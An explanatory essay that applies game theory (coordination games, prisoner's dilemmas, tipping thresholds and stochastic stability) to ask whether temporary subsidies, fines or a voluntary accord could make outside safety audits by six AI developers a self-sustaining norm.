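# Can temporary interventions make AI safety norms self-sustaining?

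## What does it mean for a safety norm to sustain itself?

In September 2026, six companies that build AI models or the chips behind them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord with the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the accord includes working with an "independent external auditor". The companies have since agreed to hire those auditors by 31 December, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. Would the companies keep having audits if the political pressure ended?

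Governments and AI developers often start a safety practice with a *temporary intervention*, which is a rule, payment, penalty or joint commitment that its makers intend to end. A *safety norm* is a safety practice that developers follow and expect one another to follow. The norm is *self-sustaining* if, without outside enforcement, no developer would gain by abandoning it while the others follow it. The answer for the six companies therefore depends on what each would gain or lose by being the one that stops.

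In a simplified example, six developers compete to sell AI models. Before each release, each developer decides whether to pay an outside firm to audit the new model, which delays the launch. We call a developer that gets the audit "safe" and one that skips it "unsafe". These labels are crude, since an unaudited model may turn out harmless and an audited one may not.

### Equilibrium, convention, norm and enforcement

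The discussion below uses the philosopher David Lewis's definition of *equilibrium* from *Convention* (1969): a combination of choices in which each person has done as well as he can, given what the others did. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on other people's choices, call this a Nash equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of two people who want to have dinner together and like two restaurants equally. If both go to Luigi's, neither would do better by going to Fabio's alone, so both going to Luigi's is an equilibrium. Both going to Fabio's is also an equilibrium, for the same reason.

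In an equilibrium, no one can do better by changing course alone. That doesn't make the equilibrium good, because everyone might be better off if several people changed course together. A practice that everybody dislikes can therefore last for years.

A *convention*, in Lewis's first and simplest definition, is a regularity in how a group behaves in a recurring situation, where everyone conforms, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform if the others do. In his example from his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both people rang back, they would get a busy signal, and if both waited, they would stay disconnected. Residents got into the habit of having the original caller ring back while the other person waited. The habit lasted about a decade, until the cut-off ended. Lewis's fuller definition also requires that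 there be an alternative regularity that could have worked, as the reverse habit would have, nearly as well. It requires common knowledge too, meaning that everyone knows about the regularity, knows that the others know, and so on.

Each time someone in Oberlin called back, other residents had a little more reason to expect it next time, and that expectation was their reason to conform. Lewis calls the result metastable, meaning that it keeps itself going but a large enough shock could end it.

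Social scientists usually mean something more by a *norm*. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, reports that definitions across the disciplines share a common core: a group approves or disapproves of some behaviour and backs its opinion with sanctions. She uses paying taxes to show why the sanctions matter. Someone who pays nothing can still use the public services that other people's taxes support, so knowing that everyone else pays is no reason to pay and may even be a temptation not to. Yet people follow such norms conditionally, much as they follow conventions. Many would accept the excuse "I did not pay my dues because nobody pays".

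"Safety norm", as defined above, is broader than Bicchieri's term. It covers both practices that work like Oberlin's telephone habit and practices that work like taxes, because much of the debate about AI safety practices is about which of the two they resemble.

*Enforcement* is whatever someone does to penalize people for leaving a practice. It can be formal, like a traffic fine, or informal, like the blacklisting and negative gossip between employers and employees that Bicchieri mentions. Someone has to do the enforcing, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) points out that this is itself a problem, because everyone benefits when a rule-breaker is punished, but punishing takes effort, so each person would rather leave it to someone else.

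A norm can be enforced even when the penalties make almost no difference to whether people follow it, as Lewis's example of driving shows. Americans drive on the right, and the highway patrol punishes those who don't. If the patrol vanished, drivers would still keep right to avoid hitting oncoming traffic. If everyone else switched to the left while the patrol kept issuing tickets for it, Lewis says he would drive on the left too and take the ticket.

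Without tax inspectors, the norm of paying tax would have to rely on conscience, habit or the neighbours' disapproval, because evading tax doesn't endanger the evader the way driving on the wrong side of the road does. These motives have some force. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on norms suggests that sanctions may matter most while a norm is forming, and that people later follow it by default until the burden becomes plainly excessive. But such a habit is a weak basis for a safety norm when complying with an audit might mean losing a product launch.

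A norm can persist because people gain little by abandoning it, or because someone punishes those who do. While the punishment is in place, the two cases look the same, with full compliance and few complaints. *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (OpenAI, 2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Jack Clark, gives an industry example of the first case, the USB standard. A manufacturer gains little by departing from the standard because its connectors would then fit hardly any devices, so no inspector has to check. An unaudited AI model would still run perfectly well on the customer's computer, so auditing would need a reason other than compatibility to sustain itself.

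### One number separates two games

Two developers, A and B, can stand in for the six. Each cell below gives A's payoff and then B's. Higher numbers are better, and each payoff combines revenue, reputation, legal trouble and anything else the developer cares about. The payoffs are illustrative, not estimates of what an audit costs or earns any real company.

| | B safe | B unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A safe** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
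| **A unsafe** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

These numbers could describe a market where customers trust the industry if both A and B audit, so both do well (4 each). If only A audits, A pays for the audit and launches late while B takes the customers (0 for A, 3 for B). If neither audits, they split the customers, who trust them less (2 each).

"Both safe" is an equilibrium because if A alone drops its audit, its payoff falls from 4 to 3, and the same is true for B. "Both unsafe" is also an equilibrium, since either one's payoff would fall from 2 to 0 if it alone began auditing. The mixed outcomes are not equilibria. The lone auditor would do better by stopping (2 instead of 0), and the one cutting corners would do better by starting to audit (4 instead of 3).

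This is a *coordination game*, in which each developer does best by doing what enough others do, so both "all safe" and "all unsafe" can last. Such a game is often called a "stag hunt", after Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay with the hunt, while any of them can catch a rabbit alone.

Suppose a developer that skips the audit while its rival audits earns 5 instead of 3, with all other payoffs unchanged, perhaps because being first to market is worth more than expected.

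| | B safe | B unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A safe** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A unsafe** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B audits, A gets 5 by skipping and 4 by auditing. If B skips, A gets 2 by skipping and 0 by auditing. A therefore does better by skipping whatever B does, and the same is true for B. "Both safe" is no longer an equilibrium. The only one left is "both unsafe", which gives each developer 2 instead of 4. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each developer gains by cutting corners whatever the others do, but all would be better off if none did.

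A temporary fine can have a lasting effect in the coordination game but not in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a government fines any developer that skips an audit 3 points. In the prisoner's dilemma, skipping now yields 2 against a safe rival and −1 against an unsafe one, while auditing still yields 4 and 0, so every developer audits. The same fine also gets every developer to audit in the coordination game. Once the government withdraws it, a developer whose rival still audits gets 4 by auditing in either game. Skipping would yield only 3 in the coordination game, so the developer keeps auditing, but it would yield 5 in the prisoner's dilemma, so there the developer stops. Because compliance is perfect in both games while the fine is in place, it can't show which game the developers are in.

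Four of the five conditions that OpenAI lists as favouring cooperation on safety correspond to changes in the payoffs in these tables. "Shared upside" raises the 4. "Low exposure", where a careful company loses little if its rival is careless, raises the 0. "Low advantage" lowers the 3 or the 5. "Shared downside", where an accident damages the whole industry, lowers the 2 (and presumably the payoff for cutting corners alone, since one careless developer is enough to cause an accident). The fifth condition, trust, concerns what each company expects of the others and does not appear in the cells.

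People disagree about which table describes real AI developers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes their situation in its headline as a prisoner's dilemma, but the right table may well differ from one safety practice to another.

"Both unsafe" in the coordination game is not a convention by Lewis's standards, because he required each person in a convention to prefer that the others conform too. An unsafe developer earns 2 when its rival is also unsafe and 3 when its rival audits alone, so it prefers a rival that audits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Seumas Miller made a similar objection about Rousseau's rabbit hunters, although Lewis himself had been willing to call rabbit catching a convention. The weaker idea of equilibrium is enough to explain what lasts, since an industry can stay unaudited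 even if no developer wants the others to go unaudited.

### The best equilibrium and the safest bet

In the coordination game, both developers do better under "both safe" than under "both unsafe". That makes "both safe" *payoff-dominant*, meaning it is the equilibrium that is best for everyone, but the developers will not necessarily reach it.

Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to audit or skip. Auditing gives A either 4 or 0, an average of 2, while skipping gives 3 or 2, an average of 2.5, so A skips. In a symmetric game with two actions, such as this one, the *risk-dominant* equilibrium is the one in which both players choose the action that is better when the other player is equally likely to do either. Here it is "both unsafe", even though both developers would prefer the other equilibrium. (The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced both terms.)

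If A thinks B will audit with probability p, auditing is worth 4p to A on average, and skipping is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Auditing is better when 4p > 2 + p, which means p must be above two thirds. Lewis measured how hard an equilibrium is to reach by how confident people must be in one another, and he gave examples in which 80 per cent confidence is too little and a sensible person hedges.

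Larger groups can make this much worse. Lewis imagines a millionaire who offers to divide his fortune among a thousand men if every one of them sends him $10. If any man doesn't, the millionaire keeps whatever he has received. All thousand would be richer if they all sent the money, but Lewis would, reasonably, keep his $10. Six developers face a milder version of this problem if auditing is worthwhile only when all of them do it. Suppose each developer thinks that each of its five rivals is 90 per cent likely to audit, independently of the others. The chance that all five will audit is then 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, which is below the two thirds needed to make auditing worthwhile. Every developer would therefore skip the audit, even though it thinks each rival is very likely to audit.

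Risk dominance can change without changing which outcomes are equilibria. If the payoff for auditing alone in the coordination game rises from 0 to 1.5, auditing averages 2.75 against 2.5 for skipping, and "both safe" becomes risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant. OpenAI's example of low exposure is a European directive that required electronics manufacturers to give up lead solder if they wanted to sell in the EU. Companies that complied had little to fear from noncompliant manufacturers, which could not sell there.

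### Regulation, subsidy and coordinated commitment

Temporary interventions come in three main kinds, and they act on different parts of the table.

Regulation lowers the payoffs for being unsafe by penalizing developers who skip the audit or by forbidding the release. An example would be a law that bars the release of unaudited models for three years. The signatories of the White House accord allowed for something similar when they wrote, as Rugaber and colleagues report, that it may eventually make sense "to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

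A subsidy raises the payoffs for being safe. For example, a government could pay the auditors' fees for the first two years. If that payment were worth 1 point, the safe developer's payoffs would rise from 4 and 0 to 5 and 1. Askell, Brundage and Clark recommend making safety precautions cheaper and easier so that companies are less tempted to ignore them. A subsidy does this for as long as the money lasts.

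A coordinated commitment such as the accord works by changing what developers expect of one another, and it need not change their payoffs. Lewis thought that declaring intentions would be enough to solve a coordination problem, even if each party openly kept the right to change its plans, because once each expects the others to act, acting is in its own interest. On that view, the accord's being voluntary is not a serious weakness if developers are in the coordination game. In the prisoner's dilemma it is close to fatal, because a developer that fully believes its rivals' declarations still gains by breaking its own, unless breaking a promise does enough harm, for example to its reputation, to reduce the payoff from 5 to below 4.

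Lewis also describes a practice that outlasts the agreement that started it. Four campers keep covering the same ground in search of firewood, so they agree that each will always search in his own direction: Morgan north, Jones east, Owen south, Griffith west. At first, perhaps, each man keeps to his direction because he promised. Years later, they have forgotten the agreement, and Thomas, who has replaced Morgan, has never heard of it. He still walks north whenever they need wood, because he will have the ground there to himself.

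## How can a temporary push have a lasting effect?

Lewis's campers kept to their directions long after forgetting the agreement, because each man would only have lost by changing. Ice hockey players in 1969 had trouble establishing a similar convention of wearing helmets. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, the economist Thomas Schelling quotes a *Newsweek* report from that year, written after a stick to the head injured Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins. The report said that few players would choose to wear a helmet. Some were vain, many thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, and others feared ridicule. But a player in a helmet stands out only while the others go without. A rule that got everyone into helmets could remove the ridicule, and perhaps the disadvantage, and players might then keep wearing them with little need for the rule.

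### The tipping threshold

The coordination game in the previous section had two developers. It extends to six if each developer's payoff depends on the share p of its rivals that audit. As when p was A's confidence in B, the payoff is 4p for auditing and 2 + p for skipping, so auditing is better when p is above two thirds. Two thirds is therefore the *tipping threshold*, the share of adopters above which the remaining developers gain by joining.

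A subsidy of s points per audited release raises the payoff from auditing to 4p + s, so the threshold falls to (2 − s)/3. Each of the six developers has five rivals. The table shows the smallest subsidy that would lead a developer to audit, assuming it audits when the two choices have equal payoffs.

| Rivals already auditing | Auditing pays | Skipping pays | Subsidy needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
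| 1 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 2.8 | none |
| 5 | 4.0 | 3.0 | none |

Suppose the subsidy ends when five of the six are auditing. Each of the five has four auditing rivals, so it gets 3.2 by continuing and 2.8 by stopping, and it continues. The sixth has five auditing rivals, so it gets 4 by joining and 3 by staying out, and it joins. All six then audit without the subsidy.

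If the subsidy ends when four of the six developers audit, auditing could spread to all six or fall to zero. Each of the four auditors has only three rivals that audit, and would gain by stopping (2.6 instead of 2.4). Each of the two holdouts has four, and would gain by starting (3.2 instead of 2.8). The count therefore rises to five and then six if a holdout reconsiders first, but falls to three and eventually zero if an auditor does. If each developer is equally likely to be first, auditing is twice as likely to fall to zero as to spread to all six. If all six reconsider at once, the four auditors stop and the two holdouts start, but those two then stop as well because so few developers are auditing.

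On this schedule, a government that offers everyone 2.0 gets all six developers to audit immediately, for 12 points. If it can choose whom to pay, it could instead recruit one more developer with each round of releases and lower the rate each time. It would pay one developer 2.0, then two developers 1.4 each, three 0.8 each and four 0.2 each, for a total of 8 points. The slower route is cheaper, but developers would release more unaudited models along the way. Development economists call a policy of moving many parties together a "big push". Their standard example is a factory in a poor country that would lose money alone but make a profit if many factories opened at once, because each factory's workers would buy the others' goods.

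If nobody is auditing and the subsidy rises slowly from zero, nothing happens until it reaches 2.0, when everybody starts. If the government then lowers it all the way back to zero, everybody keeps auditing. They would stop only if auditing became more than 1 point worse than it was before the subsidy. With no subsidy, either all six audit or none do, depending on what happened earlier. This is *hysteresis*, in which present behaviour depends on past behaviour, so removing a cause does not undo its effect.

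A temporary subsidy has no lasting effect in the prisoner's dilemma. Auditing again has a payoff of 4p, where p is the share of rivals that audit, but skipping has a payoff of 2 + 3p, so a developer needs a subsidy of 2 − p to audit. That subsidy falls from 2.0 when no rivals audit to 1.0 when all five do, so developers would stop auditing if it ended.

### Pushes that are too small

A subsidy can greatly lower the threshold and still have no effect if no one is auditing yet. At 1.5 points the threshold is one sixth, so a single auditing rival would be enough to get everyone else to audit. But the first developer needs 2.0 points, so it doesn't start.

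In *Changing the Game*, Eshaghi Gordji, Abounoori and Berahman (2026) build a theory that assumes "status-quo inertia", meaning that people stay in the old equilibrium if it is still an equilibrium after a policy. In one example, two players earn 3 each by using an old method together and 5 each by using a new one together, but a player who switches alone earns 1. A subsidy for the new method therefore has to exceed 2 to dislodge the old one, however good the new one would be for both. Offering an extra option has the same weakness, since it can leave the old equilibrium in place. They therefore favour removing the old option, or replacing it with a new one that everyone can see is the obvious choice.

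In the auditing example, removing the old option would mean banning the release of unaudited models. Eshaghi Gordji and colleagues do not consider what happens when a ban is lifted, but their assumption of inertia implies that "all safe" would persist in the coordination game, because it is the status quo when the ban ends and an equilibrium without the ban. In their prisoner's dilemma, a player gets 3 from mutual cooperation and 4 from cheating a cooperator, so the ban works only while it lasts. Inertia remains an assumption, and they say that their historical cases, which range from the Six-Day War to Netflix, are illustrations and not tests.

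Borissov and Hashimzade (2025) model a temporary tax in *Green Transition with Dynamic Social Preferences*. Each household buys either a "green" good or a polluting "brown" one. Households differ in how much they care about buying green, but all of them like the green good more if more people bought it in the previous period. Under certain conditions, the economy is stable both when nobody buys green and when everybody does, and an unstable share of green buyers in between acts as a tipping threshold. A tax high enough to convert everyone at once would work, but so would a lower one that moves the economy just past the threshold, because more households then switch in each period. The government can then reduce the tax and eventually remove it, provided that the household that cares least about buying green still prefers the green good at untaxed prices when everybody else is buying it. For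 the six developers, the matching condition is that 4 is more than 3.

Some evidence of this comes from outside models. In 2016 the Indian government suddenly cancelled its highest-value banknotes, which left the country temporarily short of cash. In *Shocks and Technology Adoption*, Crouzet, Gupta and Mezzanotti (2023) used data from a large electronic wallet provider to compare areas where the shortage was more and less severe. Use of the wallet rose and stayed higher after the shortage ended. They estimate that adoption would have been 45 per cent lower if the wallet's value to one user hadn't depended on others using it too. By that estimate, more than half of the adoption had other causes, which could include people discovering that they liked the wallet. In a March 2019 version of the paper, they also found that whether the effect lasted depended heavily on initial local conditions,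 as one would expect if the same push carried some places past a threshold and left others short of it. However, unlike a wallet, which is useless if nobody accepts it, an audited model works just as well when no other developer audits.

### Changing the payoffs

A subsidy that gets the industry past the threshold changes what each developer sees the others doing, and so what it expects them to do next, but the payoffs are the same as before once the subsidy ends. An intervention can also change the payoffs in a way that remains after it ends. In the prisoner's dilemma, only this kind of change can have a lasting effect on what developers do.

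Suppose a few years of subsidized auditing lower the cost of an audit by 1.5 points. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that audits would then get 5.5 if its rival is safe and 1.5 if its rival is unsafe, while one that skips the audit would still get 5 and 2. The developers would then be in a coordination game with a threshold of one half, so the subsidy could end once they were all auditing. A saving of less than 1 point would not be enough, and a saving of more than 2 would make auditing the better choice whatever the others did.

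Some of the saving could come from costs that a developer pays only once, such as building secure access for outsiders, documenting how it trains and tests its models, and negotiating confidentiality terms. Once it has paid these, only the recurring costs count against the next audit. *Vulnerable Technological Adoption* (Amador, 2023) models firms that face fixed costs both to implement a technology and to operate it, and whose choices affect one another because their products are complementary. In the model, a large temporary shock to productivity has a prolonged effect on how many firms use the technology. The effect can be harmful, because a shock can lead firms to abandon a technology as well as adopt it. For auditing, much depends on how large the one-time costs are relative to the recurring ones. If the main obstacle is the delay to the launch, the developer faces it again with every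 model, and earlier audits don't reduce it.

Practice could shorten the delay. Auditors learn which tests are worth running, and shared methods and competition between firms might make audits both faster and cheaper. But if developers stop buying audits when the subsidy ends, auditors will find other work and much of the saving will disappear. The lower price may therefore still depend on developers expecting one another to keep buying audits.

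Customers could also keep a practice going. Higgins, in *Financial Technology Adoption*, points out that accepting cards may be worthwhile for a shop only once enough of its customers carry them. In Mexico, the government gave a million debit cards to people who received cash benefits. Higgins found that corner shops began accepting cards in response, and that other consumers then got cards too, raising their adoption by 21 per cent. Supermarkets did not change, because most already took cards. The government gave out the cards only once, but people kept them, so the study is better evidence for a push that leaves something behind than for one that disappears completely.

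A hospital or bank that has become used to seeing audit reports might likewise require them in its purchasing contracts, and an insurer might refuse to cover unaudited models. In the prisoner's dilemma, "both safe" becomes an equilibrium if these demands reduce the 5-point payoff for skipping safety work by more than 1 point. However, a debit card is useful to its holder, while customers may not care enough about an audit, or know enough about its quality, to pay extra for one.

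### Laws that depend on the norm

Louis XIII of France outlawed duelling in 1626, and he and Louis XIV even executed officers who took part. *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (Acemoglu and Jackson, 2014) cites a historian's report that French officers fought 10,000 duels in the last 30 years of Louis XIV's reign, with more than 4,000 deaths. The authorities rarely saw a duel and had to rely on reports from participants and witnesses, who mostly approved of duelling.

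Acemoglu and Jackson model this. Each person chooses how far to go in some harmful behaviour, such as selling shoddy products, and is then matched with a partner. People have their own preferred level, but are worse off when their behaviour differs from their partner's. A law sets a maximum level. The government catches some offenders, and a partner can report others, who must then pay a fine and come down to the legal limit. Only people who obey the law can report, because a report would also draw attention to the person making it. When many people break the law, few can report violations, so breaking it is safer. The same law can therefore have one equilibrium with full compliance and another with widespread violation.

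In the version of the model that runs over time, each generation deals with the one before it. If a government suddenly imposes a much stricter limit, everyone in the first generation breaks it. The older generation is exempt and used to the old behaviour, so reporting a younger partner would only create a bigger mismatch. The society then settles into the equilibrium with the least compliance. If the government reaches the same limit in small steps, everyone obeys at each step. Acemoglu and Jackson give the example of smoking bans, which began in public places such as restaurants and cinemas and then spread to offices, with attitudes changing along the way. They prove the contrast between sudden and gradual laws only for societies where people look to the past, care a great deal about matching their partners and face little public enforcement.

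Acemoglu and Jackson treat the new law in this model as permanent, but their equations imply what would happen if it were repealed. Without a binding law, each person chooses a weighted average of their own preferred level and the previous generation's average behaviour. If personal preference has a weight of 10 per cent, average behaviour moves 10 per cent of the remaining distance back to its old level in each generation. After ten generations about a third of the law's effect would be left, and eventually none. Behaviour would be slowly returning to the only equilibrium without the law, although for a long time the norm would look self-sustaining.

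Reporting also matters for audits, because a government may find it hard to tell a thorough audit from a token one. Rival developers might notice a token audit, but those that cut the same corners have good reason not to report it.

### Two recent evolutionary models

In the calculations above, developers compare payoffs and pick the better option. In evolutionary models, they instead copy whoever is doing well, so successful strategies spread through the population.

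*Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (Ogbo, Song and Han, 2025) simulates a population of 100 firms that meet in pairs and choose between a high-profit technology and a low-profit one. Two firms that choose the same technology share its market, so their combined profit is higher if they choose different ones. Before choosing, they can pay to join an agreement under which they choose different technologies and the firm with the high-profit one compensates the other. A firm's strategy has three parts: whether to join, which technology to use if there is no agreement, and whether to honour the agreement if there is one. An institution with a limited budget can reward firms for joining, reward them for complying or punish them for breaking the agreement.

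A bigger budget produced more coordination, and rewards generally did better than punishments. Ogbo and colleagues call the advantage of rewards consistent, although punishment did somewhat better in some of their settings. At one budget level in the less profitable of their two games, rewards raised the frequency of coordination by 0.31 more than punishments did. But the institution never withdraws the incentives, so the simulations do not test whether coordination would last without them, and the payoffs suggest that it would not. A firm that joins the agreement, takes the better technology and then refuses to pay compensation earns 0.5 more than a firm that complies in one game, and 2 more in the other. Keeping the agreement is therefore closer to the prisoner's dilemma than to the coordination game. The firms in the model also want to make different choices from each other, while the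 developers in the auditing example do best when they all audit.

*Cutting Corners or Saving Lives?* (Polyak and Zdyrski, 2026) models ethical compliance in the US pharmaceutical industry by tracking the shares of firms that comply, regulators that actively inspect, and members of the public who scrutinize firms. Complying has a basic cost, plus a cost of red tape that rises steeply with what the paper calls bureaucratic friction. A subsidy for firms that comply, fines from regulators and penalties from the public all encourage compliance. Above one level of friction, all regulators are active and compliance also requires public scrutiny. Above a slightly higher level, compliance collapses.

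Polyak and Zdyrski also test whether the starting level of compliance matters, using the average friction from 2010 to 2024. When only 5 per cent of firms complied at the start, it took a subsidy of 0.35 in the model's units to get compliance above 90 per cent after 150 simulated years. When 95 per cent complied at the start, 0.325 was enough. With less than 0.30, compliance collapsed from either start. Keeping an industry compliant therefore takes a slightly smaller subsidy than making it compliant. This is because an industry that has nearly given up on compliance takes a long time to recover; Polyak and Zdyrski say the model does not have two stable states.

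Their equations contain no tipping threshold of the kind derived above, because a firm's gain from complying depends only on the regulators and the public, not on how many other firms comply. If both stop watching, compliance dies out. At low friction, compliance rises and falls in a cycle. Once more than 90 per cent of firms comply, inspecting is no longer worthwhile for regulators, so they withdraw. Compliance then falls to about 65 per cent before they return and it recovers. A full cycle takes about a century, but the data cover only 14 years, and the authors fitted eight constants to eight observations. The numbers are therefore weak evidence about drug companies, let alone AI developers. The cycle does show how a regulator could mistake high compliance for a sign that inspections are no longer needed, when the inspections are producing it.

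*Data sharing games* (2021) simulates two players learning over 1,000 rounds whether to cooperate, with a regulator that rewards cooperation only in the first 500. When the rewards were large enough, the players kept cooperating after the rewards ended, but only if the regulator continued to collect and redistribute a tax, which served as a permanent incentive. Without the tax, the players failed to cooperate even when the rewards were high.

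### An announced end date

Firms that copy past success do not anticipate the end of a subsidy, but real developers would know when it was due to end. In the coordination game, the end date alone gives them no reason to stop. Each of the six will continue if it expects at least four of its five rivals to continue, and will stop if it expects them to stop, so either expectation can be self-fulfilling.

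Developers who expect others to stop auditing when a subsidy ends may stop before it does. Suppose an audit contract covers three releases, and a developer's contract is up for renewal just before the last subsidized release. The subsidy is 2 points and everyone is still auditing. On the first release, renewing gives the developer 3 points more than skipping (4 + 2 instead of 3). If the others keep auditing after the subsidy ends, it gains 1 more point on each of the other two releases, for a total gain of 5. If they quit, it loses 2 points on each of those releases because it is auditing alone, for a total loss of 1. A developer that expects them to quit therefore does better not to renew, and it stops auditing while the subsidy is still available. Rivals who see this have another reason to doubt that auditing will last.

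*History, Expectations, and Leadership in the Evolution of Social Norms* (Acemoglu and Jackson, 2015) examines how much weight people give to the past and the future. In its model, each generation plays a coordination game with the generations before and after it. If people are sufficiently backward-looking, history alone decides whether they cooperate. Borissov and Hashimzade's households look only at what others bought in the previous period, so the tax can end without anyone worrying about what will happen afterwards. When history does not fully determine what people do in Acemoglu and Jackson's model, a society that starts with high cooperation tends to drift towards less. Prominent individuals, whose actions everyone can see, can change what later generations expect and overturn a norm of low cooperation.

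A leading AI developer could try something similar by announcing, well before the subsidy ends, that it will keep auditing. Like any declaration of intent, the announcement would be credible in the coordination game but not very credible in the prisoner's dilemma, where the developer would still gain by stopping.

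## How long would a new norm survive shocks and mistakes?

Suppose the subsidy has ended and all six developers in the coordination game are still auditing. None of them gains by stopping alone, so auditing would continue indefinitely if each always chose the better option. But a team may miss its slot with the auditor and launch anyway, or a new manager may skip an audit to see whether customers notice. One lapse does no lasting harm, because the other five keep auditing and the sixth then gains by resuming. Two lapses close together could end the norm, because a developer gains by stopping when only three of its rivals are auditing.

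Chance can also establish a norm. If enough developers in an unaudited industry happened to try an audit at about the same time, the rest would gain by joining them. Given enough time, the industry could move back and forth between the two equilibria and might spend far longer in one than in the other.

### Counting mistakes

Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if, when nearly everyone uses it, a few individuals who try something else do worse. Foster and Young pointed out in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (1990) that this idea does not capture long-run stability when random disturbances keep arriving. They instead called a state *stochastically stable* if a population spends almost all its time there in the long run when mistakes are rare but never stop.

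*Social Coordination and Social Change* (Young, 1996) describes the kind of behaviour that such models assume. In each period, a person may repeat their last choice out of inertia. Otherwise they choose the best reply to what others did in the previous period, without planning ahead, except that with a small probability they choose at random. A population that has settled on a norm can leave it only through these random mistakes, and there is always some chance that enough people will make them to move the population to another norm. The starting point therefore matters less and less over time, and the share of time that the population spends in each state approaches a fixed value.

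Counting the fewest mistakes that could dislodge each of two norms shows which one is in place for most of that time. If each mistake has probability ε, the chance of m independent mistakes together is roughly proportional to ε to the power m. If one norm can be dislodged by two mistakes and the other takes four, the first breaks down about 100 times as often as the second at an error rate of 10 per cent, and about 10,000 times as often at 1 per cent. As mistakes become rarer, the norm that is harder to dislodge is in place almost all of the time, and it is called stochastically stable.

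*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) proved that in symmetric games with two actions and two equilibria, large populations end up in the risk-dominant equilibrium. The tipping threshold explains why. If the threshold is two thirds, about two thirds of developers would have to start auditing by mistake before the rest gained by joining them, but only about a third would have to lapse for the norm to collapse. Everyone's preference for "all safe" doesn't change these numbers. *Coordination and equilibrium selection in games* reports that later work found similar results for games with more than two players.

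A norm is also easier to dislodge if one group does badly under it. In Young's example, husbands and wives have to agree on who owns their property. A sole owner gets 5 and the other spouse gets 1, while joint ownership gives each of them 3. If husbands normally own everything but a quarter of men propose joint ownership by mistake, women do as well proposing it as following the norm, because a quarter of 3 equals three quarters of 1. Three eighths of one sex would have to err to end joint ownership, so joint ownership is stochastically stable. For the same reason, an auditing norm that costs small developers much more than large ones would be easier to dislodge than one with evenly spread costs.

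### Six developers over many releases

As shown earlier, when four of the six developers audit, the industry can end up either all safe or all unsafe. It takes four mistakes to reach that point from "all unsafe", but only two from "all safe". The safe norm that the temporary subsidy put in place is therefore more fragile than the unsafe one.

Suppose each developer makes the wrong choice 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others. There are 15 ways to pick four developers out of six, and 15 ways to pick two. The chance that four err in the same round of releases is therefore about 15 × 0.05⁴, or one in 10,700, and the chance that two do is about 15 × 0.05², or one in 27. On average, it would take very roughly 10,000 rounds for enough mistakes to coincide to start auditing in an industry without it, but about 27 rounds for enough to endanger universal auditing.

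These figures assume the mistakes happen at the same time, and they ignore what happens once four developers are auditing. A fuller calculation has the developers decide one at a time, in random order, and tracks how long it takes to go from no developers auditing to all six, and from all six to none. Counting six decisions as a round, the first change takes 11,000 rounds on average and the second takes 31. In the long run, five or more developers would be auditing only 0.3 per cent of the time.

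If each developer released a model every three months, 31 rounds would take nearly eight years and 11,000 rounds about 2,800 years. These times depend heavily on the assumed error rate. If it were 1 per cent instead of 5, universal auditing would last well over a century on average. In the prisoner's dilemma, universal auditing would break down immediately.

### A small charge that stays

Suppose a government instead permanently charges developers 1 point for every unaudited release. The payoff for skipping falls from 2 + p to 1 + p, where p is again the share of rivals that audit, and the tipping threshold falls from two thirds to one third. A developer with two auditing rivals now gains by auditing (1.6 against 1.4), while one with a single auditing rival still does not (0.8 against 1.2). When two developers audit, the industry can now move to full auditing or to none, so the counts reverse,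 with four mistakes needed to undo the norm and two to establish it.

| | No charge | Permanent charge of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes needed to leave "all unsafe" | 4 | 2 |
| Mistakes needed to leave "all safe" | 2 | 4 |
| Average wait from no audits to six | 11,000 rounds | 31 rounds |
| Average wait from six audits to none | 31 rounds | 11,000 rounds |

A temporary fine of 3 points gets all six developers to audit at once. A charge of 1 cannot, because when nobody else is auditing, skipping still has a payoff of 1 and auditing has a payoff of 0. But once the fine ends, it has no effect on how many mistakes the norm can withstand, however large it was. The smaller charge keeps protecting the norm, and nobody pays it while everyone audits. The charge has to be above 0.8 to make "all safe" harder to leave than the other equilibrium. Between 0.2 and 0.8, it takes three mistakes to leave either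 one.

Someone has to notice unaudited releases to collect the charge, so this is a mild form of permanent enforcement. A temporary subsidy might leave behind cheaper audits or customers who demand them, and either would protect the norm just as well if it made auditing 1 point more attractive relative to skipping.

### Is the long run too long to matter?

Binmore and Samuelson (1994), in *Muddling Through*, divide time into four stages. In the short run, a population hardly moves from its starting point. In the medium run, it begins to respond to the payoffs, and in the long run it may reach an equilibrium, which depends on where it started. In the last stage, which they call the "ultralong run", random shocks move it between equilibria so many times that its history stops mattering. Stochastic stability describes this last stage, which can be extremely far off. In their example, 33 out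 of 100 players have to err to dislodge an equilibrium, and each errs once in a thousand decisions. If the players otherwise always choose the best reply, the expected wait is about 1.7 × 10⁷² periods.

The wait is so long mainly because there are many players. In the auditing game, with a threshold of two thirds and an error rate of 5 per cent, the norm becomes much safer as the industry grows.

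| Developers, all auditing | Lapses that endanger the norm | Chance of that many in one round |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 1 in 31 |
| 12 | 4 | 1 in 450 |
| 24 | 8 | 1 in 72,000 |
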